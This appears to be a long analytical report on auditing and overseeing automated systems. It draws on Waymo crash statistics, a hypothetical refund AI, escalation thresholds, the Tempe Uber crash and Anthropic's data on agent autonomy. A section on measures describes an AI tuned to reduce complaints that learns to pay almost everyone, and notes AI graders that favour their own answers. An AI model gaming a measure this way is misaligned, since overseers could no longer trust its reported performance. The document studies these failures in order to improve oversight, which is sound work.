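Waymo's latest comparison with human drivers covers Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco area. Waymo takes its own crashes from reports that federal rules require, and includes them regardless of fault. It compares them with police records of passenger vehicle crashes in the same counties on the same types of road, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes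 that people don't report to the police.

By this method, Waymo had 82% fewer crashes with any injury than the human benchmark, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death (about 3, compared with about 58 expected).

Waymo has an interest in the result, so the IIHS preprint is a valuable outside check. Its three authors read the company reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors or company name. They counted "maybe" as yes and settled most cases when two of the three agreed.

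| | Waymo, any injury | Teoh and colleagues, police-reportable crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | About 50 million, 2021 to 2024 |
| Waymo crashes per million miles | 0.67 | 1.28 |
| Human crashes per million miles | 3.77 | 4.06 |
| Difference | 82% lower | 68% lower |

The 95% interval for the IIHS figure is 60% to 75% lower. The figure isn't fully independent, because the researchers had to use mileage that only Waymo publishes. Jang's comparison uses the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage. In the more severe rear-end crashes, self-driving vehicles hit the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit from behind, while for human drivers the two were equally common. This can't show whether self-driving vehicles crash less often, but it agrees with the IIHS finding that Waymo's rate of rear-ending others was 91% lower.

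The size of Waymo's advantage depends on the human benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues at IIHS use 1.27. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes would raise the IIHS figure only to about 1.9. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from geography, since the IIHS figure includes Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo weights its figure most heavily toward the streets its cars use. The IIHS data still put Waymo's injury crash rate in San Francisco about 76% below the human rate, compared with 90% in Waymo's own analysis.

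Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the human fleet includes old cars and distracted drivers, so comparing it with Waymo's may mostly show the benefits of automatic emergency braking. Insurance data suggest that newer cars explain little of the gap. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study that the reinsurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo, covering claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo's bodily injury claims were 92% lower than those for all human-driven vehicles and 90% lower than those for the latest generation of them. Both human groups still include distracted and drunk drivers. Teoh and colleagues accept that beating the human average doesn't make a car "safe", because that average reflects how people actually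 drive rather than how well they could.

A better objection is that about half of the Waymo vehicles in the IIHS sample were empty, and an empty car has fewer people to injure. In the crashes Jang compared, someone was hurt in 66% of those with human drivers, 28% of those with driverless vehicles, and 44% of those with occupied driverless vehicles. Empty vehicles therefore account for about 42% of the gap between human-driven and driverless crashes. Waymo replies that airbags deploy even in empty cars, and that the rate of crashes with an airbag deployment is also 82% lower.

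Together, these studies are strong evidence that Waymo's cars have had fewer injury crashes than average human drivers on the city streets where they operate. The studies don't establish whether the same is true of deaths, which Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to analyze separately. The Arizona news report *Data* describes one death in September 2025, when a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo vehicle, fell and was hit by another car. The studies also don't cover other companies or other kinds of road. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

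Keeping the evidence up to date is a separate problem. Teoh and colleagues had to reduce 1,692 federal records to 977 distinct incidents and read the reports by hand, a process they call unsustainable as fleets grow. They recommend that regulators require every operator to report mileage by month and location. IIHS president David Harkey said in a statement quoted by CBT News that current data collection "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

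### Late and missing outcomes

The shop may learn that a receipt was forged only when the manufacturer rejects the returned item months later. The shop may never find out if the customer keeps both the item and the money. An error rate based only on known outcomes will therefore be too low, especially for the most recent cases.

Vehicle data have the same gaps, even with mandatory reporting. Jang compared the written accounts of crashes with separate data fields in the same reports. An AI model that was given only the written accounts rated 17.9% of the crashes with an airbag deployment as too minor to report to the police, because the accounts didn't mention the airbag. Waymo marks a crash as "unknown" in its serious-injury category if it can't get the police report before publication.

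The shop's best option is to investigate the sampled cases itself instead of waiting for outcomes. A clerk can check each receipt against the till records, then recheck the same cases after 90 days. The shop should also report what it doesn't know. If a sample of 200 contains 2 errors and 10 cases that nobody can resolve, the sample's error rate is between 1% and 6%.

An organisation can sometimes act on warning signs before any harm occurs. In May 2026, Waymo paused its freeway service in several cities to fix how its cars handled construction zones. Federal records contained no Waymo incidents related to freeway construction in Phoenix, according to *Data*, so a company that waited for its crash rate to rise would not have paused its service.

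### Graders who share the system's errors

A second AI model can inexpensively grade all 10,000 refunds rather than a sample, but it will miss any errors it shares with the first model. If both accept the same forged receipts, the grader will find no errors among those refunds. The rule of three would then put the error rate below 0.03%, even if it were really 1%.

Tuan and Sanyal cite research in which AI graders agreed with human judges more than 80% of the time on open-ended answers, but favoured answers that were longer, appeared in certain positions or were their own. Jang found that a grader can also adopt the viewpoint of whoever wrote the record. Jang had a Claude model read operators' crash accounts and decide which vehicle had struck the other, using only the points of contact. Other data in the reports identified 26 crashes in which the self-driving vehicle struck the other, and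 the model agreed in 7 of them.

Jang therefore based the main analysis of rear-end crashes on those other data. The refund shop can likewise give its grader evidence the AI never had, such as the till records or the returned item. People should also regrade a random sample of the cases the model graded, including ones it passed.

Another option is to edit cases in ways whose correct effect is known. Jang made such edits to 50 crash accounts. Adding a fact that should matter, such as an injury or a police visit, raised the model's rating in 94% to 100% of cases. Edits that should have made no difference, such as changing the operator's name, changed the rating about 18% of the time. The shop could use the same test to check whether a polite customer or a long explanation affects its grader's output.

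### Measures that a system learns to satisfy

Suppose the supplier tunes the refund AI to reduce complaints. Since wrongly paid customers don't complain, the easiest way to improve the measure is to pay almost everyone. Complaints then fall and the monthly report looks excellent, even though wrongful payments have risen. This can happen just because someone keeps whichever version scores best, even if the AI has no intention to deceive.

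Vehicle safety could suffer from a similar effect. Waymo's comparison includes only crashes in which something touched the Waymo vehicle, because police data leave out vehicles that nobody hit. This makes the comparison fair, but if a robotaxi brakes suddenly and two cars behind it collide with each other, the crash doesn't count against it. The crash rate also omits traffic jams caused by stopped robotaxis. Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University quoted by Infobae, argues that aggregate safety dashboards can serve as public relations by playing down such incidents.

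The organisation being measured can also change the measure. In June 2025, Waymo (2025) changed its safety website to focus on the most severe outcomes. This is reasonable because serious injuries matter more than scratches, and readers can still download the data for other outcomes. But when a company chooses what to display after collecting the data, readers can't easily tell whether it had a good reason or chose what suited it.

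The shop can protect itself by keeping its audit separate from anything used to tune the AI. The supplier may learn the overall error rate but shouldn't receive the graded cases, and the shop should draw new ones each month. Anthropic's test of its automated check on 52 overeager actions lacked this separation. Tracking a second measure that gets worse when somebody games the first also helps. For complaints, this would be the rate of wrongful payments in the audit. These precautions slow the problem, but a supplier that keeps picking the version with the best audit score will gradually fit its AI to the audit too.

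### Averages that hide a group

An overall error rate of 1% can hide a group that the process serves badly. Suppose 400 of the month's 10,000 refund requests involve gift receipts, and the AI gets 40 of them (10%) wrong. If it makes 60 errors on the other 9,600 requests, the overall rate is still 1%. A random sample of 200 requests would include about 8 gift receipts, and in roughly 43% of months none of those 8 would be wrong.

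The shop can sample such groups separately. If it grades 100 gift-receipt cases, it should find about 10 errors, too many to blame on bad luck at a 1% error rate. But to support "below 1%" for each of ten groups, the shop would need at least 3,000 error-free cases in total and 500 hours of grading.

Results for small groups are also easy to misread. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than that of human drivers, but this was based on 3 crashes, and the 95% interval ran from 62% lower to 269% higher. With more than five times the mileage, Waymo counted 9 cyclist injury crashes, compared with 65 expected from the benchmark. The larger data set also shows real differences between types of crash. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections but only 48% fewer in which one vehicle rear-ended another.

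Separate samples work only for groups that somebody thought to record. In Tuan and Sanyal's trial, the Vietnamese bank's screening agent handled 27 new customers correctly but missed two people on a sanctions list because it dropped the accents from their names. Comparing branches or age groups would not have revealed this problem. The best an organisation can do to find unexpected groups is to collect errors from every source, including complaints and staff reports, and look for what they have in common.

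### Evidence from an older version

Engin points out that AI systems, unlike medicines or aircraft, change continually after approval, so a system may behave quite differently from the approved version. If the refund shop has 300 clean cases from the old model, they are evidence about its successor only to the extent that the two models are similar, which the shop usually can't tell.

Waymo combines all its software versions in one comparison. It explains that splitting the miles by version would leave too few for reliable statistics and that recent miles make up a growing share of the total. The first point is correct, but combining versions means that years of good results could obscure a worse new version. About 50 million of Waymo's 271 million miles came in the latest three months. If injury crashes had doubled in those months, the overall rate would have risen by only about a fifth.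 To guard against this, Waymo relies on a separate assessment of each release before deployment.

Tuan and Sanyal's rule that a certificate lapses whenever the agent changes would stop the shop from relying on outdated evidence, but the shop would need new evidence with every update. It can gather much of this evidence with little work by running the new version on last month's requests with payments disabled. Where the two versions agree, they are either both right or both wrong, so a clerk has to grade only the cases where they differ. If they disagree on 150 of 10,000 requests, grading those cases takes 25 hours. If the new version is right in 90 of them and the old one in 60, the new version would have made 30 fewer errors that month.

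A rerun can't show how the new version will handle requests unlike last month's. The error rate can also rise without an update, for example once fraudsters discover a style of receipt that the AI accepts. Only new cases can reveal these problems, so the shop should restart its cumulative-sum chart after each update and temporarily grade more cases. If it grades 300 in the first week and finds no errors, it can again claim an error rate below 1%, now for the new version.

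## Handing a case back to a person

Escalation can prevent errors that an audit would find only after they had taken effect, because the process stops and a person decides the case instead. This works only if the process stops on the right cases and the person decides them better than the AI would have.

### What makes a process stop

The simplest trigger is low confidence. Many AI models can estimate the probability that each decision is right. The process hands a case back to a person when this estimate falls below a chosen cut-off.

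Confidence scores are least reliable for unfamiliar cases, because a model may give a high score to a kind of receipt it has never processed. Developers can add a separate test of how much a case differs from earlier ones. The refund shop could use a cruder test and send the clerk any receipt whose layout appears fewer than 50 times in its records.

High stakes can justify handing a case back to a person even when the AI is probably right. For example, 96% confidence may be enough for an $80 refund but not for an $800 one.

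A process can also stop because it has reached a limit. The payment service at the refund desk can hold any request above $200 for a clerk, and Claude Code's auto mode pauses for its user after three blocked actions in a row. Such limits don't depend on the model's estimate of its own ability.

Finally, a person can interrupt the process. This is the only trigger that still works when neither the model nor its surrounding software detects a problem, but it requires someone watching and a control that stops the process immediately.

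### The escalation threshold

Chow (1970) worked out where to put the cut-off for programs that recognise patterns and may decline to classify an input. The same reasoning applies to refunds. Let p be the probability that the AI's decision is right, L the loss if it is wrong, and c the cost of asking a person. If the person is always right, the expected costs are:

acting alone = (1 − p) × L

asking = c

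The AI should ask when (1 − p) × L is greater than c, which means when:

p < 1 − c / L

Suppose a wrong decision on an $80 refund loses the full $80 (L), and a clerk who earns $24 an hour spends ten minutes on the case, which costs $4 (c). The AI then acts alone only when its probability of being right (p) is above 1 − 4/80 = 0.95. Acting alone would cost $8 on average at p = 0.90, twice as much as asking the clerk, but only 80 cents at p = 0.99.

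Clerks make mistakes too. If the clerk gets a share h of the cases wrong, asking costs c + h × L, and the AI should ask only when:

p < 1 − c / L − h

At an error rate of 3%, the threshold for an $80 refund falls from 0.95 to 0.92.

| Size of refund | Clerk always right | Clerk wrong in 3% of cases | Clerk wrong in 10% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| $80 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
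| $800 | 0.995 | 0.965 | 0.895 |

The threshold never rises above 1 − h, however large the refund. Here h is the clerk's error rate on the cases that reach the clerk, which are harder than average. If the clerk is wrong in 3% of those cases and the AI in 2%, replacing the AI's decision with the clerk's makes the result worse. Sending important cases to a person therefore helps only if the person is better at them, or if the person and the AI together catch errors that either would miss alone.

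The threshold depends heavily on whose losses L includes. When the AI wrongly refuses a customer, the shop keeps the $80 and the customer loses it. If the shop counts only its own loss, say $10 in lost goodwill, the threshold is 0.60 before allowing for the clerk's errors. The AI would then refuse customers without asking anybody when it was only about 60% sure it was right. If the shop counts the customer's $80, the threshold returns to 0.95.

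Escalation also saves money only if the AI can identify the cases it is more likely to get wrong. An AI with the same 99% chance of being right on every $80 request should never escalate. But suppose 62 of the month's 100 errors fall in 500 requests that the AI marks as doubtful, and the other 38 fall in the remaining 9,500. If the AI handled every request alone, the errors would cost $8,000. Sending the 500 doubtful requests to a clerk who is wrong in 3% of cases would reduce the total cost to $6,240, including $2,000 for the clerk's time. Sending 500 randomly chosen requests instead would raise it to $10,800.

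### When the confidence score is wrong

The threshold works as intended only if the scores are calibrated, meaning, for example, that the AI is right in about 90% of the cases it scores at 0.90. Suppose the AI scores 500 requests a month at 0.97 but is right in only 85% of them. It decides all 500 alone, because 0.97 is above the threshold of 0.92. Each of these decisions costs $12 on average, while sending the case to the clerk would cost $6.40. The shop loses $2,800 a month, and the clerk never receives a case that would reveal the problem.

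An AI that is too cautious wastes money but does less harm than an overconfident one. If it gives cases a confidence score of 0.90 and is right in 99% of them, the clerk spends ten minutes reviewing each one to prevent an average loss of 80 cents.

The shop can check calibration with the cases it already audits. It groups them by score and compares each group's score with the share of correct decisions. If 85% of the decisions scored at 0.97 were correct, the shop can treat that score as 0.85 and send new cases with that score to the clerk.

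This corrects the average for the group but doesn't show which of the 500 decisions are wrong. If a good forgery and a genuine receipt both score 0.97, the shop has to hand both to a person or neither. The correction can also fail as soon as customers start sending a new kind of receipt, so even with a calibrated score the shop still needs a separate trigger for unfamiliar cases.

### Learning to defer

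A single error rate for the clerk hides large differences between cases. In a method called learning to defer, developers train a system to choose between deciding a case and handing it over, based on how well the AI and the person each do on that kind of case. They train it on past cases for which they have the AI's answer, the person's answer and the correct one.

Suppose the AI gets 10% of handwritten receipts wrong and the clerk, who can phone the seller, gets 2% wrong. With edited PDF receipts, the AI gets 15% wrong and the clerk 20%, because the forgeries look genuine on a screen. A threshold based on confidence alone would send the PDFs to the clerk first. A system that had learned to defer would send the handwritten receipts, because the 8-point improvement is worth more than the $4 it costs. It would keep the PDFs or pass them to someone with better tools.

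The main difficulty is collecting the data. The shop needs the clerks' answers on a broad range of cases, including ones the AI would normally settle, and it needs to find the correct answer to each. The data also only measure how well those clerks did at the pace they were working then. If an experienced clerk leaves or the queue doubles, the system may keep handing over cases as if the clerks were still as accurate.

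### An experiment on when to ask

How people react to an agent depends partly on when it asks for their approval. In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 450 people in the United States use an agent that wrote messages for them in a group chat with simulated members, either a weekly meeting with colleagues or a family discussion about a trip. Participants first supplied real personal information, including things they didn't want the others in the chat to know.

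One third of the participants had to approve or edit every message. Another third could only watch the agent send messages. For the rest, the agent sent most messages itself but asked for approval before sending any that a second AI model classified as sensitive. The experiment also varied how much personal information the agent could use.

Participants trusted the agent more (model coefficient 0.49) and worried less about privacy (−0.79) when it asked only about risky messages than when they had to approve every message. Their willingness to use the agent didn't differ significantly. Full autonomy didn't differ significantly from approving everything on any of these measures. Participants also felt more in control when the agent asked selectively, although they approved fewer messages. Zhang and colleagues suggest that constant requests tire people and shift responsibility onto them without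 giving them a useful sense of control.

Higher trust is an advantage only if the arrangement deserves it, and the evidence that it does is weaker. With selective requests, 68% of participants correctly recognised whether the agent had leaked sensitive information, compared with 62% with approval of every message and 58% with full autonomy. With about 150 people in each group, the gap of 6 percentage points between the first two could easily be due to chance, and about a third of participants answered incorrectly even with selective requests.

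The second model raised only 3 false alarms in 2,250 messages but missed 61 that contained sensitive information, or about 16% of the messages it should have flagged. People who experienced a missed warning reported lower trust. The main results still held when the researchers excluded everyone who had experienced an error of either kind. But nobody faced a real leak, and the study lasted about 15 minutes, so it can't show whether people would still read the requests carefully after a month.

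### Interventions in longer tasks

In tasks longer than a refund or a chat message, a person may have to step in several times before the result is usable. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on September 6, 2026, reports on how the company's researchers use coding agents. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

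This figure doesn't measure how well the agents escalate, because the published account doesn't separate unrequested corrections from cases in which the agent stopped and asked. The figure covers only successful tasks, so it leaves out those that failed because nobody stepped in. It also doesn't show that more than half would have failed without help, since a researcher may intervene to save time. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge the outcomes and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

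The figure still shows that people remain part of most successful long tasks, even at a company with strong reasons to automate them. Those people are increasingly busy with other agents. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work. A researcher who gets a question from an agent may not have followed its last five hours of work.

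### Bainbridge's argument

The threshold formula treats the person's error rate as a fixed number. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), writing about industrial plants and aircraft, gave reasons to expect it to rise as automation improves. Her argument runs as follows:

1. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate. The operator keeps the rest, an arbitrary collection of tasks for which the designers may have provided little support.
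2. The operator must also monitor the automation and, if it fails, either take over or call someone more experienced.
3. Taking over requires practised control skills, and finding the fault requires an understanding of the process.
4. Skills deteriorate without use, so an operator who was once experienced may have become inexperienced after a long period of monitoring.
5. A takeover usually comes when something is already wrong. The operator then needs unusual actions, and more skill than normal operation demands.

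Automating the easy parts of a job can therefore make the hard parts harder. Inner Airmanship's *Isn't it ironic, don't you think* (2018), an article on an aviation website, quotes the passage on lost skill, where Bainbridge warns that someone who takes over may make the process swing back and forth instead of settling it. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) adds that people need time to switch from monitoring a process to controlling it.

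The danger is greatest where handovers are rare, difficult and urgent. A clerk who decides 500 difficult refunds a month gets plenty of practice at them, perhaps more than before, unlike a clerk who receives only five. Some escalated cases are also easy, such as an ordinary $250 refund that exceeds the $200 limit.

If the argument holds, using the threshold formula could also erode the clerk's skill over time. Suppose the clerk's error rate rises from 3% to 10% for lack of practice. The threshold for an $80 refund then falls from 0.92 to 0.85, so the AI hands over fewer cases. The clerk gets even less practice, and the error rate rises again. Each adjustment would be correct given that month's figures, but the shop could end up with nobody able to decide a difficult case.

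### Taking over in a moving car

Conditionally automated cars drive themselves until they signal the driver to take over, which puts the driver in the position of Bainbridge's operator, under time pressure. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) measured how long 26 drivers in a simulator took to resume control when the car prompted them in non-emergency conditions. Before the prompt, the drivers either monitored the car or read a magazine. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control, and their times were longer and varied more when they had been reading.

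At 70 miles per hour, a car travels about 200 feet if the driver takes over in 1.9 seconds, and half a mile if the driver needs 25.7. The average takeover time is therefore of little use to a designer, because the slowest drivers also have to take over safely. A hand on the wheel also doesn't show that the driver has understood the traffic.

These delays support the claim that a takeover is hard, but they are little evidence of lost skill. Even people who had driven manually for years would need time to put down a magazine and look at the road.

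### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an automated test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own experimental driving system. An operator sat in the driver's seat to monitor the system and take over in an emergency.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the final seconds from the car's data and cameras. The timeline below comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

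| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Changes the classification repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Registers an imminent collision and suppresses braking for one second, without an alert | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
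| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages when the operator steers | Begins to steer, at 39 mph |

The operator had been streaming a television programme on a phone and looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. The NTSB named this failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin responding in time to prevent the crash.

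The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the crash, too late for the operator to respond. About 19 minutes earlier, the same operator had taken control three seconds after an alert that the system was disengaging. The operator was supposed to decide when to take over by watching the road, not by waiting for an alert.

There were signs of trouble much earlier. The system's classification of the pedestrian kept changing, and each change erased the record of her movement, so the software could not predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber's engineers had not programmed the system to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. This was an unfamiliar case, but repeated reclassification did not trigger a warning.

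Uber had also removed or underused other protections. About five months before the crash, it had reduced the crew from two operators to one. Supervisors rarely reviewed recordings from the cameras pointed at operators. Uber also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking whenever the experimental system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other.

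The crash fits Bainbridge's argument in one respect, because Uber's designers left the operator to handle the situations their system couldn't, with hardly any support. But the operator failed through inattention, not a loss of driving skill. The NTSB ruled out inexperience and lack of knowledge of the system as factors, and the operator had completed this route 73 times in automated mode. The NTSB describes long periods of distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people monitor a system less closely because it rarely fails. The operator still chose to watch a programme, and how much of the blame that choice deserves is a separate question.

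### Detection rates after exposure to AI

A better test of lost skill compares experienced people's unaided work before and after they start using AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports such a comparison at four Polish centres. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel). At the end of 2021, the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it only on certain days.

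The researchers measured the adenoma detection rate in examinations done without AI. This rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. In the three months before the centres introduced the software, doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months after, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients.

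Robert Wachter, a physician quoted by Scientific American, takes the result as a sign that even highly skilled professionals may get worse at their work as they come to depend on AI. This is plausible, but the study was observational. Nobody assigned some centres to adopt AI and others to work without it, so anything else that changed at the end of 2021 could have contributed to the result.

Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, and the centres used the free capacity for patients from the waiting list. The number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Doctors may have hurried. Budzyń and colleagues could not adjust for this because they had no data on how long each doctor spent withdrawing the camera, which is when most of the searching takes place. The later patients were also slightly younger,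 and more of them were men. After adjusting for age, sex and the reason for the examination, the researchers still found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were 31% lower in the second period.

The examinations with AI make the result harder to interpret. In the second period, doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still fewer than doctors had found without it a few months earlier. An earlier analysis of 20 randomised trials found that such software raises the detection rate by 8.1 points. Both rates could have fallen because doctors had become less attentive in general, the clinics had become busier, or the new patients had fewer adenomas. A group of similar centres that didn't adopt AI in those months would have helped separate these explanations.

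Other measures changed little. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination stayed almost the same, and doctors found cancer in 6 of the earlier patients and 8 of the later ones. These findings are too rare for the study to rule out a change.

Even if AI caused the fall, it probably didn't do so through lack of practice. The doctors still performed about 47% of their later examinations without AI, and three months is a short time to lose a skill built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who rely on such software become less motivated and less focused when they have to work without it. Such a change in habits of attention might be faster to reverse than a loss of skill, but ordinary practice might not reverse it. The study therefore gives some support to Bainbridge's conclusion, but less to her explanation.

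### Designing a useful handover

The process should warn a person early enough for them to act. The Tempe crash shows the difference between an alert three seconds before a decision and one 0.2 seconds before a collision. But earlier warnings bring more false alarms. Uber had introduced the one-second delay because it worried that the car would brake hard for hazards that weren't there. This is the trade-off in Chow's formula, with the harm from a false alarm included in c. It is much easier to manage for refunds, because the payment service can hold the money while the clerk reads. The shop's main risk is that the AI works on a request until an hour before the deadline and only then hands it over.

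The person also needs to know what has happened. For a refund, a useful summary would give the reason the AI stopped, the records it checked, the facts it couldn't establish and anything it has already done, such as promising the customer an answer. Most of the evidence for such summaries comes from studies of people approving an AI's actions rather than taking over its cases. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, stating an action's consequence may have helped reviewers, but the difference could have been due to chance. If the AI writes the summary, it may repeat the mistake that caused the problem. Software should therefore take the list of completed actions from the process's logs and leave the AI to explain its reasons.

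The shop could try to prevent the loss of skill through regular manual practice. Sending clerks 100 requests a month without the AI's verdict would take about 17 hours. If somebody establishes the correct answers, the shop can also update its figure for h. Ordinary requests won't prepare clerks for unusual ones, so the set should include difficult cases from earlier months. Uber added exercises in emergency manoeuvres to its operators' training after the crash for the same reason. Practice may not be enough, however, since the Polish doctors' unaided detection rate fell while they were still doing almost half their examinations unaided.

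Uber also went back to two operators per car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, and installed cameras that alert both the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds. The NTSB judged that the second operator and the cameras begin to address the oversight failures, but it had no crash data to measure their effect.

The most dependable protection is a safe state that the system can reach without a person's help. Volvo simulated how its standard safety system would have responded in Tempe, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact, which is less time than the operator had needed to respond earlier that evening. But it would also have braked by itself 1.4 seconds before impact. Even if the driver did nothing, the simulated car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of the 20 cases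 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, so the real result might have been worse. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it left Volvo's braking switched on and let its own system brake hard even when that could only make a collision less severe.

At the refund desk, the safe state for a case is the clerk's queue. Customers whose cases go there have to wait, so the shop needs a maximum waiting time and enough clerks to meet it. Where the work can't safely pause, as with emergency patients, someone has to follow the process closely enough to take over at any moment, which uses up much of the labour that automation would otherwise save.

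## Moving a process to more autonomy, or back to less

A stage change is a decision to give a process more autonomy, or less. The owner of the refund shop makes one when she lets the AI pay small refunds that nobody has read, and another when she has a clerk read them again after a bad month. People can also give a process more autonomy without deciding to. They approve a few actions without reading them, nothing seems to go wrong, and eventually they turn off the approval prompts. They could instead decide in advance what evidence would justify the next step, and then collect it. Most of the data on people relaxing oversight out of habit comes from coding agents, while Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals is an attempt to reduce oversight in planned stages.

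### Stepping back by habit

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed millions of interactions to find out how much freedom people give agents. In Claude Code, users who had completed fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users who had completed about 750.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often. Anthropic counts a turn from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users around 9%.

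Automatic approvals and interruptions can both become more common if people switch from approving each action to watching Claude work. Someone who approves each action can stop a bad one by refusing it, so they seldom need to interrupt. With automatic approval, they can only stop Claude in the middle of a turn by interrupting. Anthropic concludes that experienced users haven't necessarily given up oversight, and argues that people don't have to approve every action as long as they can intervene when it matters.

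Claude also stops on its own to ask questions. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), then to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%). Only 11% of stops were requests for approval before an action, so most were ordinary questions about the work rather than requests for a person to make a risky decision. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

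Supervising less out of habit can be reasonable. By the rule of three, a developer who has seen 750 sessions without a serious error can conclude that fewer than about 0.4% of such sessions go seriously wrong. But this holds only if the developer would have noticed the errors, and if the model and the work stayed the same. Anthropic released new models during the months the study covers, so part of that experience came from a different model.

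### Whether the watching works

Anthropic's study doesn't measure how many of Claude's mistakes people catch, and a higher interruption rate doesn't mean that they catch more. Suppose new users refuse an action in 6% of turns and interrupt another 5%, correcting Claude in 11% of turns. Experienced users who never get an approval prompt and interrupt 9% of turns would correct Claude less often, even though they interrupt almost twice as often. The study doesn't report refusals per turn, so it doesn't show whether the total rate of corrections rose or fell with experience.

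Many interruptions have nothing to do with errors. In a sample of 500,000, people supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32% of interruptions. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users interrupt fewer than 10% of turns. If they interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they add context or corrections in only about 3% of turns.

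An interruption also has to come in time. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, and the longest 0.1% had grown to more than 45 minutes by January 2026. Few people will watch a screen closely for 45 minutes, and a command that deletes a folder may finish before anyone has read it.

The comparison between new and experienced users also has a selection problem. It includes only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time of publication had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have wanted more autonomy from the start. Claude Code also asked for approval by default at the time, so users had to choose to reduce supervision. Now that auto mode is the default, new users can start with less supervision without choosing it.

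In Anthropic's internal figures, Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled from August to December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Employees may have stepped in less because Claude needed less help. But in Anthropic's data from other companies' agents, people are less involved in harder tasks. Some form of human involvement accompanied 87% of tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests this is because approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, which doesn't show that the harder tasks are safe to run with less human involvement.

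To find out whether watching automatically approved sessions works, researchers would have to plant known errors in them and count how many of the errors users stopped in time.

### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah law allows the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy to waive particular rules for a limited time so that companies can test AI products. In January 2026, the Utah Department of Commerce announced such an arrangement with Doctronic, a health technology company whose AI renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written (*Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026). The federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

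A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system compares the photograph with a national network's prescription records. It then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and changes in health, and either recommends a renewal or sends the case to a physician. It must escalate cases with conflicting information, and patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician. The AI is not allowed to start a treatment, change a dose or renew controlled substances.

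The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases. The parties signed it in October 2025, although it is titled a draft.

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
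| 3 | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month, and escalated cases every quarter |

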